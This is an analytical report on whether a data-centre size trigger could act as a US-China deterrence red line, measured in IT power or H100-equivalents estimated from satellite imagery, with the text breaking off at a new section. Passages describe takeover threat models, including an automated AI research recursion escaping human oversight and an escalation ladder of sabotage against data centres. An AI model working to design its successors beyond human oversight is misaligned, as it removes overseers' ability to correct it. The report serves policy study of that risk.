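# Would a Data-Centre Size Threshold Mistake Ordinary Business for a Threat? Commercial AI Campuses and Deterrence Between the United States and China

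## Why the size of a data centre was proposed as a warning sign

A cluster-size trigger is a stated size of AI computing site above which one country threatens to act against a rival. The idea comes from a debate, mostly since 2025, about how the United States and China might stop each other from building AI powerful enough to upset the balance between them. Neither government can easily learn the other's research plans, but both can photograph building sites from orbit, and the largest AI computing sites now need as much electricity as a city. This makes size a tempting threshold. The problem is that companies in both countries are building at this scale to serve paying customers.

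### Deterrence and its parts

Deterrence is the effort to discourage another state from an unwanted act by making it expect a bad result. Michael Mazarr, in *Understanding Deterrence*, distinguishes two methods. Deterrence by denial makes the rival expect the act to fail, as when a state arms an ally so well that an invasion looks hopeless. Deterrence by punishment, such as a threat of economic sanctions, makes the rival expect consequences that outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds.

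*Refining MAIM* (2025) uses Taiwan to illustrate the parts of deterrence. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. In its example, the unwanted act is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. The red line, the point that triggers a response if crossed, is the start of that attack, although Washington deliberately keeps its policy ambiguous. The threat is possible American military intervention and severe economic harm. This threat restrains Beijing only if it is credible, meaning that Beijing believes the United States can and will act.

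In the Taiwan case, the red line and the unwanted act are nearly the same event. But a state that cannot see the act itself, or would see it too late, can draw its line at an earlier, more visible step. A cluster-size trigger would be such a line, because the concern is what may go on inside a large data centre rather than the size itself.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most of this debate stems from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The proposal concerns superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds superintelligence alone may be able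 to dominate every other country if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it is complete, and the threat of sabotage may deter the state from trying.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack for fear of retaliation. The resemblance is loose, because MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. A state would strike a rival's AI project while it was still under way, without having been attacked first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

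Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. At the bottom is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the rival is doing and where. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers disrupt a model's development. Above that are overt cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or the power plants that feed it, and then physical attacks on the data centres. The top rung is broader hostilities, with threats to assets unrelated to AI. MIRI gives two reasons for escalating in steps. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker may not know whether milder methods work until it has tried them.

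The paper's appendix adds that its authors are not advocating attacks. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, still found it unclear whether they meant MAIM as a forecast or as a recommendation. The difference matters for setting a threshold, because a state that adopts deterrence as a policy has to tell its rival, at least roughly, what to avoid, while a forecast of sabotage can come true even if nobody sets a threshold.

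The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists conditions for maintaining MAIM, including clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and building data centres away from cities so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider war. Most important for the size question, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable use. Otherwise, a state might attack a data centre that only runs AI services for consumers.

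Hendrycks and Khoja's example of a red line is an activity rather than a size: an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human researchers in the loop. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks described thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and expected the process to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They consider a recursion the most plausible route to dominance, because research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. They also consider it a plausible way to lose control, since AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight. They think a red line can stay partly ambiguous and still deter, but satellites cannot photograph a recursion.

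### What a rival can see from outside

An AI data centre is a group of buildings, often called a campus, full of computers that make and run AI systems. In *Data Centers*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks such sites, treats buildings as a single data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and stand close together, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres. The buildings on a campus may or may not have network links between them. To engineers, a cluster is a set of chips connected fast enough to work together on one job, and a campus may hold one cluster or several. Despite its name, a cluster-size trigger applies to the whole campus.

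The chips do two main kinds of work. Training is the long computation that produces a model from data. Inference, or serving, means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. One site can do both and also host researchers' experiments.

Data-centre size first came to look like a sign of ambition because of training. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas for OpenAI, should have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4 when it reaches its planned size. Epoch AI estimates that it will cost $32 billion and use roughly as much electricity as Seattle. About 3,000 people were working on the site in July 2025,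 and for this reason Epoch AI doubts that a state could run such a project as secretly as the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

AI data centres are recognisable in satellite images because they need so much cooling. A rack of current AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times what is common in a data centre that does no AI work, and the equipment that sheds the heat has to stand outdoors. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes what an analyst can identify when each pixel covers half a metre or less. The main halls are very large, with flat and often pale roofs. Nearby are cooling towers with big circular fans, an electrical substation, and rows of backup generators at regular intervals. A building of similar footprint with only trucks and loading areas around it is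 probably a warehouse. Images from successive months show how construction is progressing, and FAS found that this did not always match what companies had announced. The chips are indoors and cannot be seen, which is one of several obstacles to measuring a data centre's size.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, so they are exposed to conventional attack as well as to cameras.

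By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power. That is a large share for a nonprofit working from satellite images and permits, and intelligence agencies have better tools. But more than half of the total is still outside the database, so "hard to hide" fairly describes the largest campuses, not AI computing as a whole.

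Large data centres also give governments warning because they take time to build, though the warning may last only months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's later overview reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Some builders are much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly finished Colossus 1, in Memphis, in 122 days after being told it would take two years. A government may therefore get only four months to notice a campus, interpret it and negotiate over it, even if it planned on eighteen.

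Chips and data centres appeal as a warning sign because a government can see them. Other kinds of AI progress are much less visible. A better training method can exist as a few pages of code, and a laboratory can move its best researchers to a new problem without building anything. A rival learns of such changes from spies or stolen files, if at all. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold warns that chips and data centres may therefore be poor proxies for progress.

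### MIRI's case for an earlier line

MIRI agrees with MAIM's authors that states will not sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence. It doubts that a recursion can serve as the red line. Its argument starts from a checklist of seven conditions that deterrence has to meet:

1. The rival cannot commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
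3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the threatening state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits when it decides.

MIRI criticises MAIM on several points on this list, but it regards the red line as the major weakness. Once AI systems are doing research on their own, there is almost no room for error, and some people think the remaining progress could happen too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Each new model also speeds up human researchers a little more than the one before, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI argues that drawing the line at a capability just short of recursion does not help much, because general progress produces such capabilities without anyone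 aiming for them. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training ends. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because the threat needs a line that states can monitor, and states cannot monitor the line without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure.

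MIRI therefore proposes drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A rival can watch a chip plant or a very large campus long before anything dangerous runs there. This is the closest proposal in the debate to a cluster-size trigger, although MIRI gives no figure for how much concentration would be too much. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air.

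Barnett and Scher (2025), also writing for MIRI, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only if each side can detect and stop a forbidden project within its breakout time, the time a state needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Fewer data centres and chip plants would mean a longer breakout time, which is a further reason to care about physical capacity. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries reduced their fleets and destroyed existing ships. They caution that rivals might get no early warning if a developer could reach a dangerous capability with a small amount of extra training on an existing model, and that breakout could be quick even on limited hardware once AI systems can automate research.

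Hendrycks and Khoja disagree that a recursion comes too late to serve as a line. They write that, in most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They accept that better transparency could support earlier lines with wider safety margins, so the two camps disagree more about whether an early line is needed now than about the principle of having one.

Size does well on the second and third conditions of MIRI's checklist, because a state can watch for a large campus and can state the threshold as a number. It does less well on the first, since a dangerous project that needed only a smaller site would fall below the threshold, a false negative. None of the seven conditions covers false positives, in which a site crosses the threshold but does not house the kind of project that the threat is meant to stop.

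The omission matters less for MIRI than it would for Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM and want acceptable use to continue. MIRI wants to forestall advanced AI development altogether, even if that delays some benefits, so it would want to deter a company from training a leading model even for commercial reasons. A campus that MIRI would be right to treat as a warning sign could therefore be a false alarm for Hendrycks and colleagues, and whoever sets a threshold has to decide first which purpose it serves. Even on MIRI's terms, a campus that only served finished models to customers would be a doubtful target.

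No government appears to have announced a cluster-size trigger. In April 2025 MIRI was still asking why no one had seen threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. In August 2026 Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treated even a cooperative threshold between Washington and Beijing as hypothetical. Under the agreement Daley imagined, the two governments would declare in advance, and submit to monitoring, any training run above a stated quantity of computation. That threshold would apply to training runs rather than sites, and it would depend on consent. A government may still have a number in mind, because a private warning to another government would leave no public trace.

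Daley's historical parallel applies fairly well to the size of a data centre. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests. A campus that draws a gigawatt is easier to find than a buried explosion, but Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers inside. It is therefore still an open question whether size separates dangerous projects from ordinary business.

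## Turning "cluster size" into a line that can be measured

A government that treated any AI data centre above one gigawatt as a warning would still have to say what the gigawatt measures, which buildings it adds together, whether an unfinished site counts, whether the owner matters, and whether the threshold rises as the industry grows. Each of these choices could move a well-known campus across the line.

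### The unit

Power is the usual measure of a data centre's size, because it limits how many chips a site can run. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers, storage and networking equipment. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, lighting and other overhead, which Epoch AI puts at 20 to 50 per cent. Both are measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough for about a million American homes.

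In late November 2026 Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, had 824 MW of IT power, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Whether that counts as a gigawatt depends on the unit:

| Measure | Abilene | Above 1 GW? |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 MW | No |
| Facility power, 20 per cent overhead | 989 MW | Just short |
| Facility power, 40 per cent overhead (Epoch AI's approximate ratio for this site) | about 1,150 MW | Yes |
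| Facility power, 50 per cent overhead | 1,236 MW | Yes |
| Average draw, at 60 to 80 per cent of 1,150 MW | about 690 to 920 MW | No |

The last row accounts for idle time and maintenance, which mean that data centres rarely run at full capacity. Epoch AI has used more than one of these measures. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) measured facility power and projected that Abilene would pass one gigawatt in July 2026. Its current rankings use IT power, and by that measure Abilene is still below one gigawatt.

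Facility power is a practical measure because utilities and permits often report something close to it, but it also depends on how well a site cools itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an industry average of 1.44 watts of facility power per watt of IT power at larger data centres, compared with 1.09 at Google's. At those ratios, 750 MW of computers would exceed a one-gigawatt line in an average data centre, where they would need 1,080 MW, but not in one of Google's, where they would need about 820 MW.

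The common measure of a site's computing capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. Neither power figure shows this capacity, and a chip count doesn't either, because chips differ so much. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the format that it believes most leading training runs use. The measure therefore suits training better than serving, for which other formats are more likely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure but cautions against relying on raw operations per second alone.

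Four campuses, as Epoch AI estimated them in 2026, show how far the units diverge:

| Campus | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 | Amazon Trainium |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei Ascend |
| Zhangbei, Hebei (Alibaba) | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 | Nvidia H20 |

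A threshold of one gigawatt of IT power would include New Carlisle but not Abilene, and a threshold of one million H100e would do the reverse. Chip counts are even more misleading. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 213,000 chips for Zhangbei. Abilene has roughly 400,000, about twice as many, but 32 times the computing capacity.

H100e comes closest to measuring what worries a rival, but IT power is the better unit for a line that a rival has to check from outside. This is because outsiders usually calculate H100e from an estimate of IT power and a guess about which chips are used.

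### Estimating capacity from outside

Epoch AI's analysts find most sites through news reports, company announcements and permits, and then study satellite images. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, and measure the fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products they have worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Two formulas turn this into power:

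IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak ratio of facility power to IT power

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as lights and power supplies. For the ratio in the second formula, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

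Other equipment provides a check. Backup diesel generators pollute, so American operators normally need an air permit that lists the generators' number and capacity. Builders often size them to power the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI campuses. Substations also indicate how much power a site can draw. At xAI's Colossus 1, FAS inferred that a new substation would supply about 150 MW because it was as large as an existing one, and the local utility's figures confirmed this. Permits alone can mislead. Aerial photographs of Colossus 1 in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, when xAI had been offered permits for 15.

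Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Even the lowest estimate would put all eight buildings together at about 1,110 MW, so the finished campus is over a gigawatt.

Few sites are so well documented. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, although the model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those references, so the comparison is not an independent test.

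A margin of error of a factor of 1.4 is good enough for ranking campuses but rather wide for basing a threat of force on. A site that analysts estimate at one gigawatt could easily be 0.7 or 1.4 gigawatts. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, a government that wants to be 90 per cent sure that a site exceeds one gigawatt has to wait until its estimate reaches 1.4 gigawatts.

Some errors are larger because the analyst has misidentified the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and at first put the site at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Analysts can also underestimate Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

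The errors are also likely to differ between the two countries. For Abilene, anyone can read an air permit application, a report by the developer Crusoe and the transcript of an Oracle earnings call. Epoch AI's estimate for Zhangbei relies on satellite images, its cooling model and assumptions about chip efficiency. Intelligence agencies have other sources, but using only public information, Beijing could measure a campus in Texas against the line more precisely than Washington could measure one in Hebei.

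### How Zhangbei lost three-quarters of its computing power

The step from power to computing capacity adds another assumption:

H100e = (IT power ÷ power needed per chip) × speed of each chip ÷ speed of an H100

The power needed per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and network equipment. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner probably bought in the previous quarter.

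In a table from about June 2026, Epoch AI put Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. By 14 July, its *Alibaba Zhangbei* put the site at 32,000. Nothing suggests that Alibaba had removed any chips. Epoch AI also lowered its estimate for December 2025, when three of the six buildings were running. An older version of its *Satellite explorer* gave 66,000 H100e, 85 MW and a cost of $3.2 billion for that date. The July entry gives 16,000 H100e, with the same power and cost.

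Since only the computing capacity changed, Epoch AI almost certainly changed its assumption about the chips. It now assumes the H20, which Nvidia made less powerful to comply with American export rules. The July entry does not name the earlier assumption, but the arithmetic supports this inference. Zhangbei's older figure works out at nearly 780 H100e per megawatt. A Microsoft data centre in San Antonio had about 680 when, according to Globaia's copy of the data, it ran on H100s. The older figure therefore fits chips of about the H100's class, and the newer one, about 190 per megawatt, fits the H20.

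Under a threshold of 100,000 H100e, Zhangbei would have been in violation in June but at less than a third of the threshold in July, whereas it would have exceeded a 150 MW threshold both times. If the same 169 MW ran chips like Abilene's, the site would have about 210,000 H100e, and satellite images might show no difference.

Such revisions are not rare. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's campus at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November 2026, but lowered its estimate of the campus's power only from 199 to 197 MW. It made the change because it now assumed a mixture of chips that included H20s in place of most of the Huawei chips. A week earlier, it had cut its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e because it now expected some of the chips to be of an older type.

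### Which buildings count together

The narrowest boundary is a single building. Each building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power, so a one-gigawatt line per building would miss the whole campus. A developer could also stay below almost any per-building line by putting up more, smaller buildings.

A campus boundary avoids this, but someone has to decide where the campus ends. Epoch AI's 10-kilometre rule of thumb does not settle every case. Its June table listed an expansion at Abilene separately from OpenAI's campus because Microsoft is to use the expansion, which should reach 1.5 million H100e in late 2027, more than the original. But Epoch AI also accepts a shared operator as enough to treat sites as one campus, so if Crusoe operates both parts, they could count as a single campus of about 2.5 million H100e.

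At Horinger, a government that measured power for the whole site would count ordinary computing along with AI. Workers began clearing the site's three zones at the same time, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* finds cooling suited to AI in only two of them.

A whole city is too wide a boundary for a cluster. In New Albany, Ohio, Google has a data centre across the street from one of Meta's, and Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. Adding them up would count four competitors as one project. The same problem arises in the Chinese city of Ulanqab, where several companies have campuses.

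Yet a single project can span several campuses. Chips in a training run must exchange results repeatedly, but a fast enough network can let them do this between separate campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks some groups of linked campuses as single "AI supercomputers", with training spread across them. Its top two are Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio. Although this second-hand account of a commercial firm's ranking is not evidence that any particular model was trained this way, it does show that a specialist firm considers the campus too small a unit for some purposes.

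Counting nearby sites together or separately can determine whether they cross a threshold. Epoch AI's June table separately lists three Google sites near one another, in Omaha (about 140,000 H100e), Papillion (about 80,000) and Council Bluffs, Iowa (about 160,000). None would cross a 300,000 H100e threshold alone, but together they have about 380,000. Developers also have a growing reason to link sites. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held. The largest campus in its current database, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million.

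A campus boundary can therefore cause both false alarms and misses. A big campus may hold several unconnected machines for different customers, and a dangerous run may be spread over sites that are each below the line. The campus is still the most practical boundary because outsiders can see it. A government worried about misses could count campuses it knows are linked as one, but the links are mostly buried fibre-optic cable, so finding them would take more than satellite images.

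### From cleared land to working chips

A government also has to choose the stage at which a site counts toward the threshold. Plans give the longest warning but are the least reliable. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI pulled out of the Abilene expansion after construction had begun. Companies can also announce that work is complete before it is. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna declared the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman complete. FAS found that an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was at best nearing completion in August.

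Buildings and cooling equipment are better evidence, and free satellite images are enough to show when a builder clears land or puts up a hall. It is harder to tell whether a finished hall is running, so analysts look for indirect signs. At Zhangbei they saw snow in the fan openings of some chillers and concluded that those chillers were off, since warm air would have melted it. At Horinger they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured blur that moving fans leave in an image. At Abilene they compared the numbers of parked cars.

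Even a data hall that is running may be partly empty. For some buildings at Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. Only the companies involved know when a site is full, and they may disclose this late or not at all.

Abilene's 824 MW is partly an extrapolation. In September 2026 Oracle confirmed that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumed that those two started operating on 1 November. It based this on Building 8 looking in March much as Building 3 had the previous September, and took Building 3 to have needed seven more months. However, Epoch AI's own timeline puts the start of Building 3 in late May, which would make the wait eight months and move the last two buildings to late November. With six buildings, Abilene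 is under a gigawatt even with 50 per cent overhead, so its crossing of a one-gigawatt line for facility power in November depends on the estimated start date of the last two.

Installed power and cooling are probably the best compromise for a trigger. They are visible, too expensive to build as a bluff, and usually in place a few months before all the chips are running. A government that waits for full operation may lose the time it wanted for negotiation.

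### Whose campus it is

A line could apply to every site on a rival's territory, or only to sites that certain companies own or use. The second option would spare many harmless data centres, but it would be harder to apply because several companies may share a site. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI lists xAI (now SpaceXAI), the coding company Cursor and xAI's competitor Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, so no single project necessarily has the whole machine.

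Epoch AI records a chip owner for 90 per cent of its sites but a user for only 74 per cent, and some of those entries are speculative. On 30 October 2026 it changed the chip owner of a campus in Ulanqab from the data-centre operator VNET to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and marked the new entry as a guess.

Location is easier to establish, but a data centre's users can be from another country. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. A line that applied only to Chinese territory would miss such work, while one that also covered Chinese users abroad would threaten buildings in a third country. Territory is the more workable criterion for the initial alarm. The user matters more when a government decides how to interpret the alarm, which requires other kinds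 of evidence.

### A fixed or a moving line

A fixed number is easy to communicate but soon goes out of date. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems over a longer period. In September 2024, only Colossus 1, then the largest in the world, would have exceeded a line at 100,000 H100e. By late 2026 the Ulanqab campus was also over that line, with 123,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, although it had only a twelfth of the capacity of Colossus 2. A line in megawatts goes out of date more slowly because more efficient chips do not push a campus over it, but those chips do allow campuses below the line to gain computing capacity.

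The alternative is a relative line, such as twice the size of the largest known commercial campus, or 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. It would keep pace with ordinary business, but a builder could not know years in advance where the line would be. A share of the world total is also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that its database now covers 46 per cent of that total, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, so a campus that appears to have 5 per cent could have from about 3 to 9 per cent.

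The line should not rise just because companies have found more customers if it is to serve MIRI's purpose, but a fixed line will soon fail to spare ordinary business, as Hendrycks and colleagues want. Governments could compromise on a fixed number with regular reviews, but the reviews would have to be frequent because, at the recent pace, the largest campus more than triples in capacity in a year.

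## Counting the American campuses above each line

In late November 2026 only two of the AI data centres in Epoch AI's database had more than a gigawatt of IT power, and both were in the United States. The database then held 99 sites worldwide with a combined 15.7 GW, and Epoch AI believes that it covers about 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity. The five largest sites by IT power are all American:

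| Campus | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

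These five have 28 per cent of the IT power in the database. If the line is a gigawatt of facility power, Abilene crosses it too. Prometheus would need an overhead of 48 per cent to reach a gigawatt and Fairwater Atlanta 57 per cent, well above the usual 20 per cent. The order changes quickly. In a slightly earlier version of Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle was also first, but Colossus 2 had 946 MW and Prometheus was not in the top five.

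Epoch AI's earlier forecasts give some idea of how far to trust its current ones. In November 2025 it expected five campuses to pass a gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. On its current figures, three have now passed a gigawatt, though Abilene did not do so until about November. The other two, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, are still below that level. The forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026 was nearly exact.

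### Sites above four lines

The counts below are an original tally of the site-by-site table that Epoch AI released on 11 June 2026, excluding foreign sites and a row marked as a test. Epoch AI does not publish a count of American sites above a given size. The tally uses each site's latest estimated or projected capacity as of the date in question.

| Line | First US site to reach it | US sites, 30 June 2026 | US sites, 1 January 2028 (projected) |
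|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 26 | 38 |
| 300,000 H100e | New Carlisle, June 2025 | 7 | 21 |
| 500,000 H100e | New Carlisle, March 2026 | 5 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 H100e | Colossus 2, July 2026 (projected) | 0 | 7 |

Only Colossus 1 would have crossed the 100,000 H100e line in September 2024, but at least 26 American sites would have crossed it less than two years later. By then a campus did not have to be exceptional to cross it. Meta had five campuses above the line, in Alabama, Idaho, Indiana, Texas and Utah, each with only two AI buildings in operation.

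Some of the June entries were projections a few weeks ahead. Three of the 26 sites had no computing capacity when Epoch AI released the table and were due to open by the end of the month. Without Fairwater Atlanta's expansion, due on 14 June, four sites rather than five would have been above 500,000 H100e.

Even so, the count of 26 is almost certainly too low. At the end of March 2026 the database covered only 26 per cent of global AI computing capacity. Globaia's copy of the data from September includes five more American sites that were above 100,000 H100e by the end of June, and a higher estimate that puts a sixth, Google's campus in Lancaster, Ohio, above that line too. That makes at least 32, if Epoch AI has not since moved any of the original 26 below the line. The same file adds at least 11 sites to the count for January 2028, bringing it to at least 49.

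Improving chips have also made this line harder to monitor. A site with H100s needed nearly 150 MW of IT power to reach 100,000 H100e, whereas one with Abilene's chips needs about 80 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that the threshold for including American sites in its database is roughly 100 MW when fully built. A modern site can therefore cross the line and still be too small for the database. Google's site at Arcola, Virginia, which is in the database, has about 108,000 H100e with only 77 MW.

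The counts at 500,000 and one million H100e are more complete because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. By late November two sites, Colossus 2 and Abilene, were above one million.

The projections for 2028 could be too high or too low. Seven of the 21 sites above 300,000 H100e are expected to have between 310,000 and 330,000, well within the margin of error, so moving the line to 350,000 would cut the count to 14. Two of the seven sites above one million, Abilene and Prometheus, are only just over the line, and a government that treated Abilene and its expansion as one campus would count six. The counts could also be too low, because the June table listed no future capacity for five OpenAI sites already under construction. By November Epoch AI expected one of them, in New Mexico, to reach 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028, which would almost certainly put it above one million H100e.

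A threshold based on IT power would also cover more sites. Epoch AI expects at least five American campuses to be completed by the end of 2028 with more than 1.5 GW each. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.26 GW.

### How long a line stays unusual

The lifetime of a line depends on how far above the current record it is and how fast the record grows. If the largest site has capacity R today and the record doubles every T months, the record after t months will be R × 2^(t/T). It reaches a line at k times today's record when 2^(t/T) equals k, so

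t = T × log2(k)

For computing capacity, Epoch AI bases its doubling time of seven months on ten record-setting observations. For IT power, Epoch AI found ten months. Starting from Colossus 2, the formula gives these lifetimes:

| Line as a multiple of the record | In H100e | Months until a site reaches it | In IT power | Months until a site reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 million | 7 | 2.5 GW | 10 |
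| 5 | 7.4 million | 16 | 6.2 GW | 23 |
| 10 | 14.8 million | 23 | 12.5 GW | 33 |

The two rates differ mainly because of better chips. They imply that record sites gain roughly 40 per cent more computing capacity per megawatt each year.

The formula can be checked against only one tenfold rise so far. Colossus 1 set the record at 100,000 H100e in September 2024, so by the formula the first site with a million should have appeared in August 2026. In June Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach a million on 1 July, and by November it listed the site above that figure. This is only a modest test, because Epoch AI calculated the doubling time using data from much of the same period.

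The formula is less reliable over shorter periods because the record rises in jumps. In June Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. By the formula, a line at twice Colossus 2's current capacity would last until about June 2027. In Epoch AI's June table, the first site to cross that line is the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million H100e in mid-November 2027. Epoch AI has since cut its projection for that campus to 2.3 million, so the first to cross would now be Hyperion, a Meta campus in Louisiana, with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The line would then last 12 or 13 months instead of the seven given by the formula. Epoch AI described the expected jump as a return to the trend, but the trend line would be at about five million H100e by the start of 2028.

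The growth rate is uncertain too. When Epoch AI varied its data at random to reflect the errors in its estimates, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year. A tenfold line would last 33 months at the slower rate and 17 months at the faster one. Epoch AI describes this range as illustrative, and it does not allow for a change in the trend.

Such a change is likely at some point. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the record for a single site has grown 3.3-fold. The largest site cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. Electricity is another limit. A 12.5 GW campus would need more power for its computers alone than New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

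A line high enough to last two years would have to be at about 16 million H100e, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips operating in the world at the end of 2025. It would be of little use as a warning in the meantime, because a company could put almost that much computing capacity on one campus without crossing it. A lower line would give more warning, but ordinary projects would soon cross it.

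These lifetimes also run only until the first site crosses the line, and others tend to follow quickly. New Carlisle was the only American site at 300,000 H100e in June 2025, and a year later there were seven.

### Whether customers are paying for the growth

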